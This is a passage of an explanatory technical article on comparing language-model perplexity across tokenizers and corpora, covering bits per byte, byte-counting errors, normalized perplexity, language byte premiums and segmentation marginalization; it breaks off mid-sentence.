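# Measuring domain perplexity comparably across tokenizers and evaluation corpora

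## What loss and perplexity measure, and why two figures may not be comparable

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it produces a probability for every small chunk of text that could come next. Its developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until the chunks that actually come next get higher probabilities. Loss and perplexity are two closely related measures of how well a model predicts a particular text, and lower is better for both. Researchers often use them to compare base models, which have been through this first stage of training, called pretraining, but not through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

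The chunks are called tokens. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens using a procedure that the developers fix before pretraining. The number of different tokens it can produce is its vocabulary size, which is 50,257 for GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, and 28,896 for BioMedLM, which Stanford and Databricks researchers trained only on biomedical papers. Models with different tokenizers have different prediction tasks on the same page of text, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing their figures.

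### From probabilities to perplexity

At each position in a text, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), a blog post with working code, shows this using the largest version of GPT-2 and a short passage about unicorns that speak English. After the words "spoke perfect", the model gives "English" a probability of about 65%, "Spanish" 18% and "Latin" 2%, and spreads the rest across the other tokens.

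Scoring a text requires only the probability, at each position, of the token that actually came next. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a single pass through the model yields these probabilities for every position at once. The first token has nothing before it, so evaluators commonly put a beginning-of-text marker in front of it.

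This example uses the text "The drug inhibits thrombin" (thrombin is an enzyme that makes blood clot). It treats each word as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| drug | 1/16 | 2.773 | 4 |
| inhibits | 1/32 | 3.466 | 5 |
| thrombin | 1/256 | 5.545 | 8 |
| Whole text | 1/1,048,576 | 13.863 | 20 |

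The probability of the whole text is the product of the four, a little under one in a million. Such products soon become too small to work with. Skeptric's passage is only 46 tokens long, yet its probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰, which the computer at first rounded to zero. Logarithms solve the problem by turning the product into a sum. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it is zero for a token that the model predicted with certainty and grows as the probability falls. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is to base 2. Bits are easier to picture because each one stands for a halving of the probability, so a token with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Dividing a loss in nats by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits.

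The total loss on the example is 13.863 nats. The other two figures follow from it:

loss per token = total loss ÷ number of tokens = 13.863 ÷ 4 = 3.466 nats

perplexity = e^(loss per token) = e^3.466 = 32

Papers also call the loss per token cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A perplexity of 32 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability therefore has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. That would be 50,257 with GPT-2's tokenizer and 28,896 with BioMedLM's, although neither untrained model has learned anything.

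On the unicorn passage, Skeptric gets a total loss of 136.7 nats, or 2.91 per token, which is a perplexity of 18.3. The total covers 47 predictions because the code also scores an end-of-text marker after the last sentence. GPT-2 gave the marker a probability of about 0.0013%, so this one prediction adds 11.3 nats, a twelfth of the total. Without it, the perplexity would be 15.3 for the same model, tokenizer and passage.

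### Total loss as the length of a compressed file

The total loss, before any normalization, equals the size in bits, to within a bit or two, of the file produced by compressing the text with the model's predictions.

The method is arithmetic coding, which divides a line from 0 to 1 among all the tokens in the vocabulary in proportion to their probabilities. "The" gets a segment one eighth of the line long. That segment is then divided in the same way, using the model's predictions for the second token, and "drug" gets a sixteenth of it. After four tokens the remaining segment is 1/1,048,576 of the line. The compressed file only needs to store a number inside that segment. Each binary digit halves the region where the number can lie, so specifying it takes about 20 digits, which are the 20 bits of total loss in the table. To decompress the file, a computer running the same model repeats the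 divisions and notes at each step which token's segment contains the number.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the length of the code at no more than the total loss in bits plus 2. Skeptric encoded the unicorn passage in 60 decimal digits, where the loss implied a minimum of 59.4, and then restored it exactly. This reduced the passage from 231 bytes to about 25. Mazor and colleagues also proved that an efficient compressor can be turned into an equally good next-token predictor if it is monotone, meaning that compressed texts sort in the same order as the originals.

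The length of the compressed file doesn't include the model, which is also needed to decompress it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard compression program gzip. If the parameters are counted as part of the file, Chinchilla's version is 140 times larger than the original. It makes sense to leave the parameters out when judging prediction, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models as compressors, does so.

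Even then, 8.3% and 32.3% are not directly comparable. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, which gave it an advantage. But it was at a disadvantage in having to compress the text in 2,048-byte pieces, while gzip could use the whole file. On the same short pieces, gzip's result worsened to 48.1%. Someone who had only the two percentages would not know about either difference.

### How a tokenizer is built, and what it does to specialist text

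Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts with single characters as the vocabulary, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this as many times as the developers choose, and each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several. In the paper's toy example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and the first four merges produce "r" with an end-of-word mark, then "lo", "low", and "er" with the mark. The tokenizer can then represent "lower", which was not a training word, as "low" plus "er".

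The text a tokenizer is trained on determines which words count as frequent. *BioMedLM* (Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues, 2024) uses a tokenizer trained on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. That tokenizer keeps "thrombin" whole, while GPT-2's splits it into "th", "rom" and "bin".

A second model, tested on the same invented sentence, splits "thrombin" into three pieces but is exactly as good at predicting the word. It gives "th" a probability of 1/32, "rom" 1/4 and "bin" 1/2, which multiply to 1/256, as before. The total loss is still 20 bits and the compressed file is the same length, but there are now six tokens instead of four, so the loss per token drops from 3.47 nats to 2.31 and the perplexity from 32 to 10.1. Anyone who saw only the perplexities would think the second model was far better.

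Real tokens behave like this too. In Skeptric's passage, GPT-2 gave "unic" a probability of 0.04% at its first appearance and the following "orns" 99.96%. The second token adds almost nothing to the total loss but adds one to the number of tokens. A larger vocabulary has the opposite effect because it leaves fewer tokens, each harder to predict, as Delétang and colleagues note.

General-purpose tokenizers tend to fragment technical vocabulary. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Token to Token Pair*, give the example of "Spirometry", a lung function test, which a standard tokenizer splits into "Spi", "rom" and "etry". Tokenization of programming code varies even more, because a tokenizer's designers also decide whether a token may contain spaces or punctuation. *CodeBPE* (2023) compares several such rules on a short Python program whose first line is `for i in range(df.shape[1]):`. That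 line takes fourteen tokens, counting the line break, under the strictest rule and six under the loosest, which makes "for i in range" a single token.

The differences between widely used tokenizers are smaller, but not negligible. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, measured how many tokens various tokenizers need for the same text, relative to the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models. On code, GPT-4's tokenizer needs 25% fewer tokens than Llama's, and GPT-2's needs 19% more. On English prose, GPT-2's needs 14% fewer. If one model used GPT-2's tokenizer and another used Llama's, and both compressed every text equally well, the first would show a loss per token about 16% higher on English and about 16% lower on code. It would seem unusually good at code entirely because of its tokenizer.

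Two tokenizers with the same vocabulary size can still split a text into different numbers of tokens. The tokenizer of the open model *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) has 50,257 entries, as many as GPT-2's, but they include a token for every run of up to 24 spaces, so indented code takes fewer tokens. The usual remedy is to report bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. The number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer.

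### Domains, and why people measure loss on them

A domain is a kind of text with its own vocabulary and style, such as medicine, law or code, but researchers usually define it by source. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text used to train several open models, has separate parts for PubMed, the code-sharing site GitHub and the legal collection FreeLaw. A "medical" loss may well be the loss on the PubMed part. Journal articles are not much like a physician's notes or a radiology report, so a domain's name can suggest broader coverage than the text provides.

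Domain loss is appealing partly because nobody has to write exam questions or grade answers. Grading is difficult because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and, as Biderman and colleagues point out, the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings agree are the models being evaluated. Loss avoids this problem because it is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the text itself. Many commercial services do not provide those probabilities, so outsiders can apply the method most easily to models they can download and run themselves.

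Loss also reflects small changes in a model, because it shifts with any change in the probability of the correct token, whereas an exam score changes only when an answer flips between wrong and right. During the training of BioMedLM, Bolton and colleagues saw perplexity on PubMed text improve steadily through 300 billion tokens, nearly nine passes over the same data. They had been unsure whether so much repetition would help. Results on their preliminary tests of biomedical tasks improved as well. A single training run does not establish that loss moves smoothly in every domain, but the way loss is calculated gives some reason to expect it.

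A third advantage of loss is that it can be measured before any fine-tuning. Base models have not been trained to follow instructions, so their exam results depend heavily on how the evaluator lays out the question. Biderman and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, an open base model, on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 40.2% when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, but 25.9% when they listed the options and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. A score near chance may therefore reflect the layout more than a lack of knowledge, a problem that loss on running text avoids.

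For these reasons, people treat domain loss as an early sign of what a base model could be trained to do. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers. It describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's latent capabilities, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw them out. A base model's potential matters most when the model is released, because anyone who downloads it can train it further, and tests of the released version may not show what it would do after that training.

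A difference in domain loss can be attributed to the models only if five things are held fixed or corrected for. The first is the tokenizer, which determines the number of tokens over which the total loss is averaged. The text must be byte-for-byte identical for both models, and it must represent the domain it is named for. Prior exposure must be ruled out or estimated, since a model can score very well on a page because that page, or a near copy, was in its training data. The scoring procedure must match, including the markers at the start and end of a document and the amount of earlier text available for each prediction. The averaging rule must also match, because weighting every byte equally and weighting every domain equally can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

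## Converting loss per token into bits per byte

Converting a loss per token into bits per byte requires only the text's token count and byte count.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose a model splits a text of B bytes into N tokens and has a loss of L nats per token. Its total loss is N × L nats. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) turns the nats into bits, and dividing by B spreads the bits over the bytes:

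bits per byte = (N × L) ÷ (ln 2 × B)

Since B ÷ N is the average number of bytes per token, this is the same as:

bits per byte = loss per token in nats ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

If only the perplexity is available, its natural logarithm gives the loss per token. Forgetting to divide by ln 2 makes every figure 31% too low. Models converted in the same way keep their ranking, but their figures can't be compared with published values.

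In this invented example, two models score the same text of 1,000,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Loss per token | 2.20 nats | 2.60 nats |
| Perplexity | 9.03 | 13.46 |
| Total loss in nats | 550,000 | 520,000 |
| Total loss in bits | 793,482 | 750,201 |
| Bits per byte | 0.793 | 0.750 |

Model B predicts the text better than model A, even though A's perplexity is a third lower. B's loss per token is 18% higher than A's, but each of its tokens covers 25% more text. The two models would predict the text equally well if B's loss per token were 2.75.

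A byte holds 8 bits, so dividing bits per byte by 8 gives the compressed file's size as a share of the original: 9.9% for model A and 9.4% for model B. Multiplying the share by 8 converts it back, so the 8.3% that Delétang and colleagues measured for Chinchilla on Wikipedia is 0.66 bits per byte, and gzip's 32.3% is 2.58. The sentence "The drug inhibits thrombin" is 26 bytes long and had a total loss of 20 bits with either tokenizer, so the perplexities of 32 and 10.1 both become 0.77 bits per byte.

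The conversion works because a test set contains the same amount of information however it is segmented, as Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*. They had trained a model that reads single bytes and needed to compare it with earlier results on the same benchmark, most of which came from models that read whole words. Their test set has 826,189 bytes and 159,658 words, or 5.17 bytes per word. Their model scored 0.874 bits per byte, which is 4.52 bits per word, or a word perplexity of 2^4.52 = 23.0. One of the word models had also scored 23.0. The byte model's perplexity per byte is 1.83, and reporting that number instead would have made it look many times better than the word model, even though their word perplexities were equal.

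The principle holds only if the tokenizer is reversible, as *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. Even then, the conversion does not remove every effect of the tokenizer, because a model also gives some probability to token sequences that its tokenizer never produces.

### Words, characters or bytes

Bytes are not the only possible denominator. If the text in the example has 160,000 words and 980,000 characters, the results are as follows.

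| Total loss in bits, divided by the number of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (each model's own) | 3.17 | 3.75 |
| Words | 4.96 | 4.69 |
| Characters | 0.810 | 0.766 |
| Bytes | 0.793 | 0.750 |

Model B's loss is 5.5% lower whether it is divided by the number of words, characters or bytes. On a single text, dividing every model's total loss by the same count ranks the models correctly, whichever count is used. The choice between the three depends on how easily someone else can reproduce the count.

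Words are the oldest unit for reporting perplexity. NLP-progress' *Language modeling* describes how researchers prepared the Penn Treebank, for years a standard test. They lowercased the text, removed the punctuation and replaced all but the 10,000 most frequent words with a single unknown-word token. Every model then predicted the same sequence of words, so their perplexities were comparable. Subword tokenizers ended this comparability, and the change still causes confusion. For example, Skeptric points out that Hugging Face's documentation reports GPT-2's perplexity on the WikiText-2 benchmark per token, although results on that benchmark are per word.

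In *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, Mielke recalls reading a paper that claimed it could not compare its results with earlier ones because the segmentation differed. Mielke responded with a 2019 blog post, which argued that such comparisons are possible if done properly. Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022) drew on that post in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning*, where they divided every model's loss by the number of words in the sentence.

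Word counts are easy to interpret but depend on how a word is defined. Splitting at spaces turns the Python line `for i in range(df.shape[1]):` into four words, the last of which is `range(df.shape[1]):`. Chinese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so a whole clause would count as one word. Counting characters avoids this problem but has a smaller ambiguity. In Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, the letter é can be a single character or a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical, but the second is two Unicode characters and one visible letter. The byte count is unambiguous for a given file because it is the file's size.

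Biderman and colleagues credit the Pile with popularizing bits per byte in 2020. Their software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, reports bits per byte, word-level perplexity and byte-level perplexity, all calculated from the same total loss. Byte-level perplexity is 2 to the power of the bits per byte, so it would be 1.73 for model A and 1.68 for model B. The longer formula in Biderman and colleagues' appendix has an extra minus sign and would give negative values, so the formula that starts from perplexity is the better one to copy.

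### Making the loss and the bytes cover the same text

The formula is simple, so most wrong results come from measuring the loss on one text and counting the bytes of another.

The byte count should come from the original text, encoded as UTF-8. Counting bytes in the decoded tokens is riskier because many tokenizers can split a character between tokens. For example, the single-character é takes two bytes, and a tokenizer without a token for it may use one token per byte. Neither byte is valid text by itself, so a program that decodes tokens one at a time will often replace each with a three-byte replacement symbol. The program then counts six bytes instead of two, which makes the bits per byte too low. Counting characters instead of bytes, as Python's `len(text)` does, makes the result too high. The error is tiny in English but nearly doubles the figure in Russian, where every letter takes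 two bytes.

Some tokenizers also change the text before splitting it. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, all taken from existing models, and listed how each tokenizer treats its input. Those of Qwen-3 and Aya merge a letter and a separate accent into one character, while TokenMonster's separates them. XGLM's also replaces special characters with plain ones, so 10² becomes 102. XGLM's and mBERT's turn every tab, line break and run of spaces into a single space, which destroys the layout of code. The other nine, including those of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, don't change the text.

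If a tokenizer discards part of the text, no choice of denominator makes the model's bits per byte comparable with those of models that scored the full text. Suppose a tokenizer discards 150,000 bytes of spaces from a 1,000,000-byte collection of code, and the model's total loss on the rest is 600,000 bits. Dividing by the original size gives 0.60 bits per byte, but this counts 150,000 bytes the model did not predict. Dividing by the remaining 850,000 bytes gives 0.71, which is correct for the remaining text, but that text is harder than the original because indentation is easy to predict.

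An evaluator can catch such problems in advance by tokenizing each document, decoding all its tokens together and checking that the result matches the original byte for byte. If only the accents differ, the evaluator may only need to convert the whole corpus to one Unicode form that all the tokenizers preserve. If a tokenizer discards spaces, the evaluator has to leave its model out of a comparison on code.

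Unknown-word tokens cause a similar error. Google's *Measuring Perplexity, Out-of-Vocabulary Rate, and N-gram Hit-Ratios* (2013), the notes to a word-level benchmark, works through the sentence "I like bench-marking", whose last word is missing from the vocabulary. The model predicts "I", "like", the unknown-word token and an end-of-sentence marker, and the perplexity averages over those four predictions. This is fair only among models with the same vocabulary. In the thrombin sentence, the last word contributed 8 bits. A model without that word in its vocabulary might give the unknown-word token a probability of 1/8, which adds only 3 bits. Its score would improve from 0.77 to 0.58 bits per byte, even though it predicted only that some rare word came next, not which one. Skipping unknown words is no better because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues note, it favours the model with more of them.

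This would be a serious problem for domain comparisons if it were still common, because specialist text contains many rare words. Most current tokenizers avoid it by encoding unfamiliar characters as bytes. Of the 14 tokenizers in TokSuite, only mBERT's uses an unknown token, and TokenMonster's skips text that its vocabulary does not cover.

Markers at the start and end of a document take up no bytes in the file. A start marker adds nothing to the loss because the model does not have to predict it, but an end marker does add to the loss. On Skeptric's short unicorn passage, the end marker raises GPT-2's result from 0.78 to 0.85 bits per byte. The same marker would add less than 0.002 on a document of 10,000 bytes. Whether to count it therefore matters most for collections of short texts, such as abstracts or forum posts.

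Google includes the end marker because a model needs to predict where a sentence ends to assign a probability to the complete sentence. Choe and colleagues counted end-of-sentence tokens as words and newline characters as bytes, so that each sentence ending appeared in both counts. Leaving the marker out is usually safer when comparing base models on domain text, because developers differ in how they mark the ends of documents during training. Either way, the evaluator must apply the same rule to every model. If an evaluator runs a model without a start marker, the model makes no prediction for the first token, so the evaluator must also exclude that token's bytes from the count.

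The last common mistake is to borrow the number of bytes per token from another text, which is tempting when a developer publishes only a loss per token. Wang and colleagues give around 4 bytes as typical, but the subword tokenizer they used averages 4.56 on their training data, so the typical figure would be 12% too low even there. GPT-2's tokenizer averages 5.0 bytes per token on the unicorn passage but about 2.6 on TokSuite's training text, which mixes English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

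Converting losses on one domain with bytes per token measured on another can reverse a ranking. GPT-2's tokenizer needs fewer tokens than Llama's on English prose but more on code. If two models' losses on code are converted using each tokenizer's bytes per token on English, then by Dagan and colleagues' counts, the bits per byte of the model with GPT-2's tokenizer will be 28% too low relative to that of the model with Llama's. This error is far larger than the 5.5% gap between models A and B. Wang and colleagues use their figure of 4.56 only to estimate training compute and the amount of training text. To calculate bits per byte, they count the bytes of the evaluation text itself.

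### Dividing by the logarithm of vocabulary size

An appendix to *TokSuite* shows training curves labelled bits per byte, but describes the measure as the loss divided by log₂ of the vocabulary size. That is a different quantity, because it doesn't depend on the number of bytes. An untrained model's loss per token is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so if the loss is also in bits, the ratio is the fraction of an untrained model's loss that remains after training. It is 1 for a model that has learned nothing and 0 for one that predicts perfectly.

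The ratio can rank models wrongly. If model A has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and model B has one of 100,000, A's ratio is 3.17 ÷ 15.6 = 0.203 and B's is 3.75 ÷ 16.6 = 0.226. A's lower ratio again makes it look better, although B would compress the text into a smaller file.

Vocabulary size is a poor guide to how much text a token covers. In *TokSuite*, TokenMonster's tokenizer has 32,000 entries and Phi-3's has 32,064, so the logarithms of their vocabulary sizes are nearly equal. But the same number of training tokens covered 216 gigabytes of text with TokenMonster's tokenizer and 287 gigabytes, a third more, with Phi-3's. Gemma-2's tokens cover 4.7 times as much text as those of ByT5, which reads single bytes, but the logarithm of Gemma-2's vocabulary size is only 2.2 times as large.

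Byte-level models offer a quick check on any implementation. Each of their tokens is one byte, so their loss in bits per token equals their bits per byte. If ByT5's loss were 0.90 bits per token, a correct program would print 0.90. A program that mistakenly divided by the base-2 logarithm of the 259-token vocabulary size would print 0.11.

Because the curves converge to similar values, Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that their models are comparably well trained. This conclusion doesn't follow if they calculated the measure as they describe it. However, the mistake may be only in the description and the curves may be correct, which readers can check in the public training code. Their main results don't depend on this measure, because they are accuracy scores on multiple-choice questions.

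### Weighted perplexity

Taylor and McCoy propose a correction that keeps the familiar scale of perplexity. They choose one tokenizer as a reference and divide every model's total loss by the number of tokens that it produces on the text:

normalized perplexity = perplexity^(model's tokens ÷ reference tokens)

They tested 18 base models on WikiText-2, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. Four pairs of models changed places, including these two:

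| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Normalized perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.104 | 4.989 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.740 | 4.899 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.802 | 10.628 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.195 | 10.195 |

These are real cases of the reversal in the invented example. All four swaps are between neighbours in the ranking, so on this text the tokenizer affected the order of closely matched models but not the broad order.

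The method produces the same ranking as bits per byte because the number of reference tokens is a shared denominator, like the number of words. Converting the results to perplexities doesn't change the ranking either, since exponentiating a set of values preserves their order. Bauwens (2024) makes the same point about loss per character in *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity*.

The size of the differences, however, depends on the reference. Model A's normalized perplexity is 13% higher than model B's with A's tokenizer as the reference (9.03 against 8.00) and 16% higher with B's (15.64 against 13.46). In bits per byte, which needs no reference tokenizer, A is 5.8% higher. The percentage correction to perplexity also depends on the model's starting perplexity. Taylor and McCoy report that tokenization changes perplexity by up to 21.6%, the figure for Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral 8x22B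 produces the same number of tokens, 13.8% more than Llama 3, but its perplexity rises by only 16.3%, because the correction raises a lower starting perplexity to the same power. Bits per byte would correct both by 13.8%.

Normalized perplexity may suit readers who are used to perplexities, and Taylor and McCoy could calculate it from the output of llama.cpp. But it requires running the reference tokenizer on every new text, whereas the size of a file is always available.

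Their token counts also hint at how hard it is to score exactly the same text with each tokenizer. Five of the six are multiples of 512, which suggests that the program scored whole blocks of tokens and dropped the remainder. If so, it left out a slightly different piece of the end of the text for each tokenizer, less than 0.2% of the whole. That is too little to undo the swap between Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 3 27B, whose total losses differ by 1.1%, but it could easily change the order of Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, whose total losses differ by less than 0.1%.

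### Comparisons across languages

Bits per byte can be used to compare models on the same text. It does not show whether a model is better at one language than another, because the same content takes up different numbers of bytes in different languages. UTF-8 uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two or more for a character in any other script.

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured byte premiums for 1,155 languages using translations of the same passages. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes it needs divided by the number another language needs for the same content. Relative to English, the premium is 1.82 for Russian, 2.37 for Hindi and 5.10 for Burmese. If a model's total loss is 8,000 bits on both a 10,000-byte English document and its 51,000-byte Burmese translation, the model predicts the content equally well in both languages but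 scores 0.80 bits per byte in English and 0.16 in Burmese.

Much of the extra length is predictable. For example, every letter of the modern Georgian alphabet takes three bytes, and the first two are always the same. Arnett and colleagues found that compressing the texts with gzip reduces a premium of 4.0 to about 1.7. The score looks so good because the redundant bytes enlarge the denominator but add almost nothing to the loss.

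With translated passages, an evaluator can skip the division and compare the total bits for each passage. Mielke also favours this kind of measure for comparing models within a language. Without translations, multiplying bits per byte by the byte premium gives a rough correction. For Burmese, 0.157 × 5.10 brings the score back to 0.80. The published premiums may not suit specialist text. They agree closely across two general collections of translations and the Bible, with correlations above 0.9, but premiums from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights have a correlation of only 0.18 with the Bible's. Arnett and colleagues suggest that this is because the Declaration is so short, and perhaps because its language is more specialized.

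Two models can still be compared on the same Burmese text, since the byte count is the same for both. In a corpus that mixes languages, however, a pooled average gives Russian articles 1.8 times the weight of English articles with the same content.

Domains within one language also differ in how predictable their text is. Source code contains indentation and repeated names that are easy to predict, so a model with lower bits per byte on code than on court opinions does not necessarily know more about programming than about law.

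## Tokenizer effects that remain after conversion

Dividing by bytes gives two models the same denominator, but the tokenizer still affects the total loss in the numerator. The usual calculation leaves out part of the probability that a model assigns to a text, and that part differs between models, but the effect is usually below 1% of the score. A tokenizer also makes some texts more probable than others before any training. This effect is very large at first, but training removes nearly all of it.

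### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer turns each text into one token sequence, its standard segmentation, but other sequences from the same vocabulary spell the same text. For example, GPT-2's standard segmentation of "thrombin" is "th", "rom" and "bin", but "t", "h", "rom" and "bin" also spell it, because the vocabulary includes every individual letter. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) counts 78 sequences that spell "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary, and the number can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

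Developers normally train models only on standard segmentations. But the softmax function never produces a probability of exactly zero, so a model always gives the other sequences some probability as well. The probability that the model would generate a text, in whatever pieces, is a sum over all of them:

P(text) = P(standard segmentation) + P(all other token sequences that spell the text)

The usual loss uses only the first term. The sum is at least as large as that term, and a larger probability means a smaller loss, so the usual bits per byte is an upper bound on the model's real bits per byte.

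In the invented thrombin example, the model that splits the word into three pieces gives the standard segmentation a probability of 1/256, or 8 bits. If the other segmentations have a combined probability of 1/1,024, the word's total probability is 5/1,024, or 7.68 bits. The score for the sentence then drops 1.6%, from 0.769 to 0.757 bits per byte.

The usual figure is still a valid code length, because a compressor that encodes the standard segmentation produces a file of that size. The model's probabilities allow a shorter file, however.

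### How large the gap is

A long text has too many segmentations to score one by one, so researchers estimate the sum of their probabilities by importance sampling. They draw segmentations at random from a known distribution, divide the model's probability for each one by its probability of being drawn, and average the results. The division corrects for some segmentations being more likely to be drawn than others, but the estimate is noisy if the segmentations that contribute most to the sum are rarely drawn.

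Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained models on English and German news. Their tokenizer assigns a probability to every segmentation, so they used it to sample 128 segmentations of each document. With their best estimates, perplexity per word fell from 22.62 to 22.56 on news, from 60.22 to 59.71 on Wikipedia, and from 179.20 to 175.87 on abstracts of scientific papers. The last drop is 1.9% in perplexity but only about 0.4% in bits, because bits depend on the logarithm of perplexity.

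Sampling can also overestimate perplexity. On German web pages, one of Cao and Rimell's estimators gave a perplexity of 206.89, although the standard segmentation alone gave 194.02. The total probability of all segmentations can't be smaller than the probability of one of them, so the estimate was too high. Always including the standard segmentation among the samples lowered it to 192.84.

Most alternative segmentations contribute little to the sum, partly because models are very sensitive to how a repeated word is split. On the scientific abstracts, the average loss on a word was 9.94 at its first appearance, 3.97 when it was repeated in the same pieces, and 14.93 when it was repeated in different ones. Only about five segmentations of each abstract contributed much.

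The tokenizers in most current models don't assign probabilities to segmentations. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, got around this by using the language model itself as the sampling rule. Their program cuts the text into blocks of about one word, lists up to 128 segmentations of each block, scores them with the model, and draws one in proportion to its score. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model. These are some of their results, in bits per character:

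| Text | Model | Standard segmentation | Estimated sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 1.108 | 1.103 | 0.5% |
| Twitter | GPT-2 | 1.961 | 1.930 | 1.6% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.023 | 1.003 | 2.0% |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.2% |
| Python code | BLOOM | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.6% |
| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.605 | 0.599 | 1.0% |
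| French | BLOOM | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.1% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.243 | 1.227 | 1.3% |

The gap tends to be larger on text unlike the training data and in languages with little training data. It also seems to depend on long, rare words. The sampling rule had a more than 99.9% chance of drawing the standard segmentation for 90% of the blocks in Wikipedia. The chance was below 50% for 0.7% of the blocks, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine". Drug names and anatomical terms are also long and rare, so the gap is probably larger on medical text than on news.

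The gap affects a comparison only when it differs between the two models, and it can differ a lot. On the transcribed speeches, GPT-2's score is 13.4% higher than BLOOM's with the standard segmentation and 11.4% higher with the sum. If GPT-2's score had been only 1% higher with the standard segmentation, the same correction would have reversed the models' order.

### Exact byte-level probabilities

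Newer methods convert a token model into one that predicts single bytes, so the choice of segmentation no longer matters. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a token model has a statistically equivalent byte-level counterpart. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives a method for byte-pair encoding that also extends to tokenizers built from characters instead of bytes. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) instead restricts a model to standard segmentations, so there are no other segmentations whose probabilities must be added.

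The method of Vieira and colleagues computes character probabilities from token probabilities. For the text "Hello, worl", it collects every token sequence that spells those characters, including sequences whose last token runs past the end, such as one that finishes with " world". The sum of their probabilities is the probability that a text begins with "Hello, worl". Dividing that by the corresponding sum for "Hello, wor" gives the probability that the next character is "l". With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 36,608 such sequences even for this short text, so in practice the method keeps only the most probable ones.

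Vieira and colleagues report much larger gaps than the earlier studies. Bits per byte fell by 16% to 19% across their four models, including from 0.76 to 0.64 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the drop to the probability that models give to other segmentations, one of which is often more probable than the standard one. They used only the first 4,000 bytes of a WikiText test set, about as much text as one of the hundred sequences that Chirkova and colleagues scored for most of their datasets. The similar drop in four different models also suggests a common cause, such as unusual formatting in that sample or a difference between the two calculations.

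Chirkova and colleagues' estimates are a better guide to the typical size of the gap because they cover far more text, though only for two small, older models. When two models are within about 2% of each other, an evaluator can measure the gap directly on a sample of the domain text. At the fastest setting Vieira and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B processed 36 bytes per second on one GPU, so a one-million-byte sample would take almost eight hours.

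### Untrained models do not tie

Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), for example, calls it a "tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity". *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tests this claim on untrained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo argue that if a metric were independent of the tokenizer, models that have learned nothing would all get the same score.

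Since an untrained model's loss per token is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, its score is:

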